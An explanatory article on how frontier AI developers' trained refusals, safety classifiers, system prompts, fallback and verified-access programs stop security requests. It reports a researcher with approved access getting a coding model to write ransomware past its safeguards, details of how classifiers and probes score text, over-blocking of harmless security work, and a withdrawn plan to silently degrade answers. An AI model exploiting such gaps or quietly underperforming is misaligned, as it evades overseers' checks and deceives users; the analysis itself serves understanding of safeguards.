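# Why frontier AI models refuse security work: trained refusals, separate classifiers and system prompts

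## How a security request comes to be refused

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Programmers and security staff use them to look for flaws in code, analyse malicious software, investigate break-ins and test defences. The same skills help criminals, so the companies that build the models restrict part of this work, and the systems sometimes refuse requests that users consider ordinary. A refusal, in the broad sense, means that the system declines a request, stops it or deliberately answers only part of it.

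Refusals have three sources. In a trained refusal, the model itself turns down the request because its developer trained it to refuse requests of that kind. A classifier is a separate system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity for disallowed content; when it stops a request, this is called a block. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or an application places before the user's messages, and it can forbid whole subjects.

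### The path of a request

When a programmer asks a coding tool to check a file for security flaws, the tool puts a system prompt before the request and adds the earlier conversation, often with files, saved notes and search results. It sends all of this to the model developer's API, the interface through which other programs reach the model.

A classifier may read the input before the model starts to respond. Anthropic, explaining the biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model, describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that check for requests to do restricted work and for harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on that model also cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

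If nothing stops the request, the model may write an answer or a refusal, or it may call a tool to open a file, run a command or search the web. The tool's result comes back as new text for the model to read, and the cycle begins again. A security agent, a model that runs tools over many steps to audit code or investigate an incident, goes through this cycle many times in one job. Each round adds text that a classifier may flag or that the model may decline to act on.

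A classifier may also read the output as the model produces it. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, says a refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer, and advises them to treat the partial text as incomplete. With certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI can instead hold the answer back, showing a notice that an extra safety check is running and then either the answer or the line "This content can't be shown". If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems judge risky, the extra check can apply for a while to everything it sends, including requests that have nothing to do with security. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may also suspend access to a model on the API, and requests then return an error with the code cyber_policy. A harmless request may therefore be refused because of what the account did earlier.

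### Three sources, five forms

Developers treat training and classifiers as separate layers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and adding automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. In an account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists classifiers as one layer alongside safety training, access controls and later monitoring of use.

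A system prompt works only through the model, which has learned in training how much weight to give it. The two are therefore not fully separate, although Anthropic lists changes to training and changes to the system prompts of deployed models as two different ways to correct harmful output. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, so that neither users nor application developers can override its hard rules, but their instructions can override a larger set of defaults. A customer-service bot may decline to discuss malware solely because of its owner's instructions, but the model still writes the refusal, which reads like a trained one.

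These sources produce refusals of several forms, and most of the forms resemble something else.

| Form | What the user sees | What it can pass for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit decline | Ordinary prose, often with a reason or an alternative | A trained refusal, when a system prompt was the cause, or the reverse |
| Partial answer | An answer that omits steps or stays general | Lack of ability |
| Block | An error, a special status or an empty reply | A technical fault, or the model's own decision |
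| Fallback (a less capable model takes over the flagged request) | An answer, usually with a notice of the switch | The stronger model's work |
| Stop in the middle of a task | An agent that halts with the job half done | A crash, or a finished job |

A refusal is hardest to detect when the model still gives a partial answer. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to limit its effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests about building frontier AI models. After an outcry, the company apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback, as it already did for cyber and biology requests. The plan never covered security work, but it shows that a developer can build such a safeguard, and a user could not have told it apart from a model that was simply bad at the task.

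Fallback is easy to spot in Anthropic's own apps, where a notice announces the switch and a label names the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. On the API, programmers must ask for fallback in each request, and it is harder to spot. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic may route later turns straight to the weaker model. Those turns carry no marker of a switch, but the usage record and the name of the model that replied show the fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns programmers about this. Anyone who logs the model they requested, and not the model that answered, will credit Fable 5 with the work of the older Opus 4.8.

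Monitoring that counts only errors will miss a block, because Anthropic's API returns it as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", often with no content. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that the stop reason on such a turn can be "end_turn", which normally means the model has finished. A program has to check a second field to find the refusal, and even that field can be empty.

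Anthropic's documents disagree on whether the stop reason "refusal" identifies the source of a refusal. *Handle streaming refusals* reserves it for classifiers and has the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues write that classifier blocks and model refusals both carry it, and that a category field, with values such as "cyber" or "bio", shows which classifier acted. In its guide to stop reasons for people who build agents, Anthropic calls it the simplest way to detect that the model has declined. The safest reading is that a "refusal" with the category "cyber" came from a classifier, while one with no category could have come from either a classifier or the model.

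### Dual use

Security requests are hard to sort because much of the work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, a program might copy an incoming message into a fixed space in memory without checking the message's length. The program's maintainer and an attacker both need to know where the flaw is, which messages reach it and what happens when one is too long, and they may ask a model about it in exactly the same words. The maintainer then uses the answer to add a length check, while the attacker uses it to build a message that crashes the program or takes control of it.

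OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that can be the first step towards a patch or a break-in. Anthropic makes the same point about code scanning. For riskier work such as penetration testing (an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission), it says the difference between legitimate and harmful use lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A request seldom proves either, since anyone can type "my code". The model and the classifier therefore have to judge from wording and context, and they will wrongly block some honest users' requests. Anthropic accepts some of these mistakes deliberately, setting its classifiers to stop some harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin.

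### A question about git

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one such case. In April 2026 Graham Helton, a security practitioner, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to help find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks. Git is the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and a hook is a script that git runs automatically at a set moment, such as before it records a change. Helton was asking how a standard tool works, but such options matter both to developers who want to automate tests and to attackers looking for a way to run code unnoticed.

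Claude Code returned an "API Error" that cited "restrictions on violative cyber content" and named Anthropic's Usage Policy. The error text linked to a form for the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for users whose work it has checked. It also suggested editing the last message or starting a new session, and switching to an older model if the refusals continued.

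The stock wording of that message suggests that it came from a classifier. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, had reported the same notice earlier that month from other researchers, including Tim Becker, who saw it each time he tried to resume exploit-development sessions. Bricken and colleagues later printed the same sentence, under the category "cyber", as their example of a classifier block, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows it beside an empty reply in its documentation. A model writing its own refusals would be very unlikely to produce an identical sentence for different people, on different tasks, months apart.

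The suggested remedies also fit this explanation. Anthropic's list of Claude Code errors attributes the message's opening words to a Usage Policy check that evaluates the full conversation. Sending a new message leaves the offending text in place, which explains the advice to go back or start afresh. The same list notes that policy checks vary by model, which explains the suggestion to switch models. The offer of verification makes sense only if Anthropic can change the restriction for one customer. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes that arrangement, in which Anthropic automatically blocks high-risk dual-use work but can lift the blocks for approved defenders.

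Helton applied for approval to do dual-use work and received it within days, on the condition that some tasks, including writing ransomware, stayed forbidden. He then got Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, to write ransomware anyway. Neither the model's training nor a classifier stopped this task, which Anthropic lists as prohibited for everyone. One example cannot show whether the classifier missed it or the approval had loosened more than Anthropic intended. Helton also does not report asking the git question again after approval, which would have been a better test of what had changed.

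The error does not identify the text that triggered the check, so users have to guess. It may have been the question, an earlier turn, or a file that Claude Code had read. PiunikaWeb reported that harmless follow-up messages failed when something earlier in the conversation had already triggered the restriction. In a thread titled *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* on the forum for Cursor, another coding tool, one developer described spending two days tracing in his head what the model might touch or think while it worked on his prompts.

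The error also doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to the model's input or to the start of its output, or how close the case was to the threshold. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether the model by itself would have answered the git question in full or declined, because the block came before there was an answer to examine.

### Why the source matters

Blocked requests make it harder to measure what models can do. A tester who counts blocked tasks as failures will record a low score for a model that might have solved them, while letting a fallback model take over will mix two models' results. Testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) addresses both problems. It records a classifier's decline under a separate status, "content_filter", and makes fallback an explicit setting.

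The source also determines what a user can do about a refusal. Helton's application form was a sensible response to a block, since Anthropic controls its classifiers and can adjust them for an approved account. The form would not change a restrictive system prompt, which only the people who run the application can rewrite. If the refusal is trained into the model, the user can supply missing facts, such as who owns the system and who authorised the test, or switch to a model that its developer trained differently. A user may need more than one of these remedies. In its October 2026 guide to the *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet both "model refusals and classifier blocks" on work that their approval allows.

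## What developers document about trained refusals and system prompts

The "model refusals" in Anthropic's warning come from training. In the first and longest stage, a language model learns to predict text, and nothing teaches it to refuse requests. Developers add refusals afterwards, and OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it does this.

### How a model learns to refuse

OpenAI first writes a policy for each category of risky request, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, specifying which outputs are safe and which are unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow such policies.

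OpenAI next produces training examples. It takes a request, attaches the relevant policy with an instruction to consult it, and gives both to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another model discards examples whose answers break the policy. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the new model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it can apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI had already used this technique, which it calls deliberative alignment, for its o1 and o3 models.

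In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers many requests and other models score the answers. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The refusal policy exists in the finished model only as changes to a huge number of numerical weights, so nobody can look up a list of forbidden requests. These changes make a refusal more or less likely after a given request. The model also picks each piece of its answer partly by chance, so the same request can get help on the first attempt and a refusal on the second. Yuan and colleagues generated four answers to every test request and graded each separately.

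Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more harmful. In its reasoning before the refusal, o3 described the material as "probably disallowed", much as a person might when applying a half-remembered policy to a borderline case.

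Training examples cover only a small fraction of what people ask, so the model has to generalize to requests it has never seen. OpenAI can measure how well it does this only by testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model in September 2026, describes a test of Astra's resistance to hostile prompts. Half of those prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

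The biology results in the same document show the trade-off. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones, both better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But training also made it less likely to answer harmless requests. It answered 97.8% of them, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

### From refusals to partial answers

Older refusal training taught models to refuse a request if its intent looked harmful and otherwise to help in full. This works badly for dual-use security work. Yuan and colleagues proposed judging the answer instead of the request. Their method, "safe completion", trains the model to help as much as it can without writing anything the policy forbids.

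The model now learns three responses from the examples. It answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely meet any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

During reinforcement learning, one score between 0 and 1 measures how well the answer keeps to the policy (*s*) and another measures how helpful it is (*h*). The reward is their product:

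*r = h × s*

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. With invented numbers, a complete exploit might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but nearly useless, and might get a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains which versions have the flaw and how to check for them could score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the partial answer. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can also get a good reward, because the helpfulness score counts indirect help.

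OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model should still refuse a user who openly states a plan to do harm, even if the request is for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

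To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one on refusals and one on safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were a little more helpful than the refusal model's on harmless and dual-use requests, and scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated the two models about equally safe, but found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

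GPT-5 also scored nine percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence. Even so, OpenAI ran the study on its own models, and the results for "illicit" requests combine cybersecurity with biology and other kinds of wrongdoing. They show that the method works for risky questions in a chat window, which is a very different setting from a security agent running tools for hours.

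The study's helpfulness scale gives the second-highest mark to an answer that meets only part of a request or offers a suitable alternative. The developer can therefore count an answer as a success even if it fails a security tester who needed the missing part. The answer may also omit the fact that the model withheld something.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two possible outcomes when default GPT-5.5 receives the same security prompt. The prompt asks for a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates a flaw, for a published vulnerability in React, a popular library for building web pages. The user may receive a block notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", or the model itself may decline to write the exploit and offer a scanner for vulnerable versions, rules for searching logs, or a document on how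 to fix the problem.

Other developers and researchers have taken similar approaches. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet described preferring more helpful responses that still follow the policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places safe completions within a growing body of research on better safe answers, and proposes adding explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

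### What OpenAI reports about Astra

OpenAI still trains its models this way, with additions for agents. The Astra system card describes teaching the model to refuse cyber tasks that OpenAI's policy disallows. Since the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also added practice environments, built from records of real cyber-related use, in which the model must both answer and act safely.

OpenAI runs its main safe-completion tests without the surrounding safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. The tests mainly measure whether the response and any actions stay within policy. A full answer to a harmless question passes, and so does a partial answer or a flat refusal. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much help users get, and OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately. OpenAI says that, by this separate measure, Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse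 harmless requests.

Astra also has a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. With this setting on, the model refuses most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. If two people send the same request, one may get an answer while the other gets a trained refusal because OpenAI considers their account higher risk. The model writes both replies, and the wording won't necessarily reveal which setting is on.

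### Variants trained to refuse less

Further training can remove some of the refusals that earlier training put into a model, and OpenAI has done this repeatedly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) dates the company's cyber-specific safety training to GPT-5.2. It also announces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned (trained further on selected material) so that it refuses legitimate security work less often. This version also gained new abilities, including the analysis of compiled programs without their source code.

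OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in May, mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A model's willingness to do security work is therefore at least partly separable from its skill at it. The full version, released in June, was both more permissive and more capable. It succeeded on 39.5% of tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

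In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits or getting around a login. Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and only 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders that removes the system-level guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

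Removing the guardrails added half a percentage point, while changing the model added 93. On these requests, almost all of the refusal came from Sol's weights. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap, since Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on two of OpenAI's other security tests, one on developing exploits and one on finding and reporting flaws.

The balance is quite different for less extreme work, as the Astra system card shows:

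| Requests completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Astra's standard figures for the first two rows were just as low, at 2.4% and 7.4%. For proof-of-concept exploits, most refusals disappeared when OpenAI changed the access level without changing the model. Training therefore accounts for a small share of refusals to demonstrate a known flaw, a larger share of refusals to simulate an attack, and nearly all refusals of the advanced requests.

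In the React example, default GPT-5.5 sometimes declined in its own words, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit. This is unexpected if Daybreak Blue and the earlier trusted-access level changed only the classifiers, because the model's trained refusals should then have stayed the same. Chance could explain a single example, or approval may also change something the model can see, such as its instructions. The advanced requests are consistent with a change to the classifiers alone, because Sol refused them at both access levels.

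OpenAI's published sample answers support that reading. When asked for a tool to get past the Mac's password store and read a browser's cookies, Sol declined in nearly the same words with and without its guardrails. GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, even though OpenAI had trained it to be permissive, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Overall, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. OpenAI said in May that its safeguards would still block users with trusted access to GPT-5.5 from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. That list describes what the whole system blocks, so it doesn't show which of these tasks the model would refuse by itself.

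OpenAI announced a GPT-6 successor in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026, and described it as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Researchers normally set such a scope in writing, so a permissive model's behavior still depends on how it treats written instructions.

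### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI sets out its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the September 2025 version, "root" rules come first, and no message can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by the application developer's and then the user's. Defaults that anyone may change come last.

The model mostly follows this order. OpenAI tests it with hostile prompts in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of them. The test shows that a restriction in a system prompt holds, but not how readily a permission in a system prompt loosens the restrictions the model learned in training.

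Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's character and conduct, relies more on judgement. The January 2026 version distinguishes Anthropic, "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, following them even without a stated reason if a legitimate one is plausible. It should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. Operators can narrow or widen Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and can tell it to believe what users say about their occupation. Claude should scrutinise instructions that unlock a behaviour more closely than those that ask for more caution.

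Under the constitution, there are a few things no operator can authorise, including cyber operations that are clearly meant to do harm and could cause substantial damage. Most security work falls well short of that, so an operator's description of the setting can legitimately change the model's answer.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, it told the model not to write or explain malicious code, including exploits, even if the user seemed to have a good reason. Anthropic says these prompts do not apply to the API, so a programmer who moved the same question from the app to the API in 2025 would have used the same model without that instruction.

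In June 2025, Microsoft released the source code of its Copilot Chat extension, including the instructions it gave the model. Microsoft instructed the model to answer requests for harmful content only with "Sorry, I can't assist with that." The rule was general and did not mention security. Because such an instruction makes a model repeat a stock sentence, identical wording alone does not prove that a classifier was involved.

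### Why the model can't check a claim of authorisation

A penetration tester might write in the system prompt that a client has approved an attack on its own servers, but the model can't check this with the client. Attaching a signed contract provides only limited evidence, because anyone could have written it. Under the Model Spec, files and tool results have no authority by default, so the contract is information for the model to weigh rather than an instruction it must follow.

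Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine the range of people who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. A claim of authorisation makes an honest purpose more likely and, if false, shifts some of the blame to the user. That may be enough to justify helping with a port scan of a test server, but it may not be enough for a tool that could do serious damage if one sender in a thousand misused it.

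OpenAI's documents compare how two models responded to the same prompt, which asked them to test the React exploit by running a command on a live website and gave no evidence of who owned the site. GPT-5.5 with trusted access turned the task into a safer check of systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and verified it against a local test copy. OpenAI had decided whom to trust by choosing which accounts could use each model, rather than relying on the conversation.

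OpenAI tells approved defenders to write down which systems and actions are authorised. It also advises them to enforce those limits with permission settings and to run the agent in an isolated environment. The permission settings still apply if the model misinterprets the written scope or doesn't follow it.

### What a system prompt can and can't change

Both developers' rules allow a system prompt to relax some trained refusals. Where a refusal is only a default, an application developer can describe a legitimate security product and ask for fuller answers, and the model should take this into account. A system prompt cannot relax hard rules. In the many cases between defaults and hard rules, instructions may or may not change the model's response, and OpenAI's practice suggests that their effect is limited. The company would have had much less reason to train GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less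 if a paragraph of instructions had been enough to make Sol complete the advanced requests. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page offers gpt-5.6-cyber to programmers as a separate model, not as a setting on Sol.

Instructions in the system prompt do not control a classifier. OpenAI describes a first check that determines whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology, and a second that compares the response with a list of prohibited kinds of help. The documented way to get a more permissive configuration is to have the account approved. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, the Cyber Verification Program.

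The system prompt may still influence a classifier as part of the text it reads, and the effect could go either way. A page about exploits and penetration testing would make the conversation look more like cybersecurity to the first check, but a description of an authorised test might make a borderline answer look more acceptable to the second.

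## What developers document about classifiers, fallback and verified access

A classifier's training examples largely determine how it classifies a description of an authorised test. Anthropic has published two papers on how it produces such examples and trains classifiers on them. Both deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers, including those for cybersecurity, as an extension of its earlier classifier work.

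### From a written list to a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that shapes Claude's character. In their chemistry example, allowed topics include the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals.

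A language model without refusal training then writes requests that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers make more examples by translating and rewording these. They add attacks written by a model, and a large pool of ordinary harmless text so that the classifier learns what normal use looks like. Finally, they train another language model on all of this to tell harmful text from harmless text.

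Sharma and colleagues call the allowed entries essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to flag chemistry in general. Similarly, a cyber classifier trained on many examples of exploit writing and few of patching might treat any detailed discussion of a memory error as a warning sign.

A developer can revise the list, generate new examples and train a new classifier without retraining the main model. This makes it much quicker to tighten or loosen a classifier than a trained refusal. Anthropic added a stricter cyber classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks in June 2026, and in August it adjusted the model's biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it.

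### What a classifier reads

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Once that estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

The second classifier checked answers without the user's request, which can make a harmful answer look harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. Attackers found it harder to get past, but it needed about 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers.

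To reduce compute, the researchers put a lighter check in front of the compute-intensive classifier. The check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The developer can make the first check oversensitive because a false alarm there sends the exchange to the classifier instead of causing a refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. As a language model works, it represents the text in long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

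*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. During training, the researchers averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a harmless answer to be flagged. If the smoothed score is high enough, a second classifier checks the exchange. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

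Anthropic began using probes for cybersecurity in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected them to cause some friction for legitimate researchers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar two-step system for Opus 5, which Anthropic released later that year. A probe reads the model's activations on every request, and a second model judges the input and output of any request the probe flags.

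A probe is a classifier separate from the model, even though it reads the model's internal activations. It writes no text, and training it doesn't change the model. A flag means that the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges in the probe's training data. It isn't evidence of whether the model was about to help or decline.

OpenAI's first check sorts conversations by subject, whereas Anthropic's, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. A harmless conversation about malware would therefore normally go on to OpenAI's second check, while Anthropic's probe could clear it straight away. The user would notice a difference only if the second check wrongly flagged the conversation.

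### Where to set the threshold

Anthropic's published refusal rates vary widely with the classifiers' settings. Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype to be strict, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They then expanded the list of harmless uses, reset the thresholds and built a new version for chemical weapons. The new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of test attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

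In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of requests. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement probably has causes other than the new design. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% of the computation those older classifiers used.

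Developers choose the classifier's threshold, and lowering it catches more misuse but also stops more harmless work. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations.

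Malicious requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. At its strict setting, the classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table compares this with a looser setting, also invented.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
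|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct blocks | 950 | 800 |
| False blocks | 9,990 | 999 |
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 9% | about 44% |

The strict setting blocks 10,940 requests, only about 9% of which are malicious. The looser setting blocks almost 9,000 fewer honest requests but lets through 150 more malicious ones. The better choice depends on how much harm the answers to those 150 requests could do, so a developer may set a stricter threshold for a more capable model.

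False blocks also fall unevenly on users. Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless requests in the example concern security and account for 9,000 of the 9,990 false blocks. The system would then block 45% of harmless security requests and about 0.1% of other harmless requests, while its overall false-positive rate would still be 1%. The weapons papers report some unevenness of this kind. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

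Sharma and colleagues generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate when they used a larger classifier or more training data. But if a program's maintainer and an attacker send exactly the same text, a classifier that receives only the text must give both the same score, however well it was trained.

### Fable 5's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should tell apart, in four categories.

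| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software, running denial-of-service attacks | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
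| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, installing patches | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic ranks the categories by risk, without requiring proof of bad intent. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software to test it. It prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

Searching for vulnerabilities counts as low-risk if other models or tools could find the same flaw, and high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it. This boundary moves as other models improve. It is probably also hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The classifier has to judge from the request, the code and whatever the model has written so far.

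Anthropic chose a simpler rule for Opus 5. The company says the model's safeguards match Fable 5's, except that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Searches of compiled programs remain blocked. A classifier can detect source code much more easily than it can estimate how rare a skill is. The news site SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The simpler rule probably explains part of that difference, though Anthropic also made the classifiers less restrictive overall.

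### The wider safety margin

The safety margin covers most of the low-risk category and many benign uses, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The margin also gives some protection against tricks, since a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material.

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, because Fable 5 is far better at hacking and the company wanted to offer its other abilities to everyone. It released the model on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same and that the behaviour falls within the safety margin.

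Even so, Anthropic trained an additional classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, programmers doing no security work could therefore be blocked more often than at launch.

The published categories describe what Anthropic intends, and users may experience something different. The July list of benign uses includes malware reverse engineering, or taking malicious software apart to see how it works. In October, however, Anthropic warned that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and suggested that affected professionals apply for verification.

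The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different models and Anthropic says its classifiers may change over time. False positives can also occur because an analyst who studies ransomware has to show it to the model, and a classifier trained to stop people from writing ransomware may react to the code itself. An analyst therefore can't assume that work described as "benign" will get through.

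### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5 and confirmed in its launch announcement that they are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with the full set of classifiers and gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies access to Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows unusually directly what classifiers do. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks with fallback turned off, so that flagged requests failed, the classifiers kept it from making any progress. A lack of skill can't explain this, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. By contrast, when OpenAI removed the guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate at which it completed advanced requests barely changed. Similar refusals can therefore come mainly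 from classifiers at one company and mainly from training at another.

Anthropic's test doesn't show how much Fable 5 would refuse if the classifiers were off. The company also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 should share that training because it is the same underlying model. A defender who moves from Fable to Mythos may therefore avoid the classifier blocks but still get refusals that come from training.

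Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. It says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 again share one underlying model, and that their benchmark scores differ because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks.

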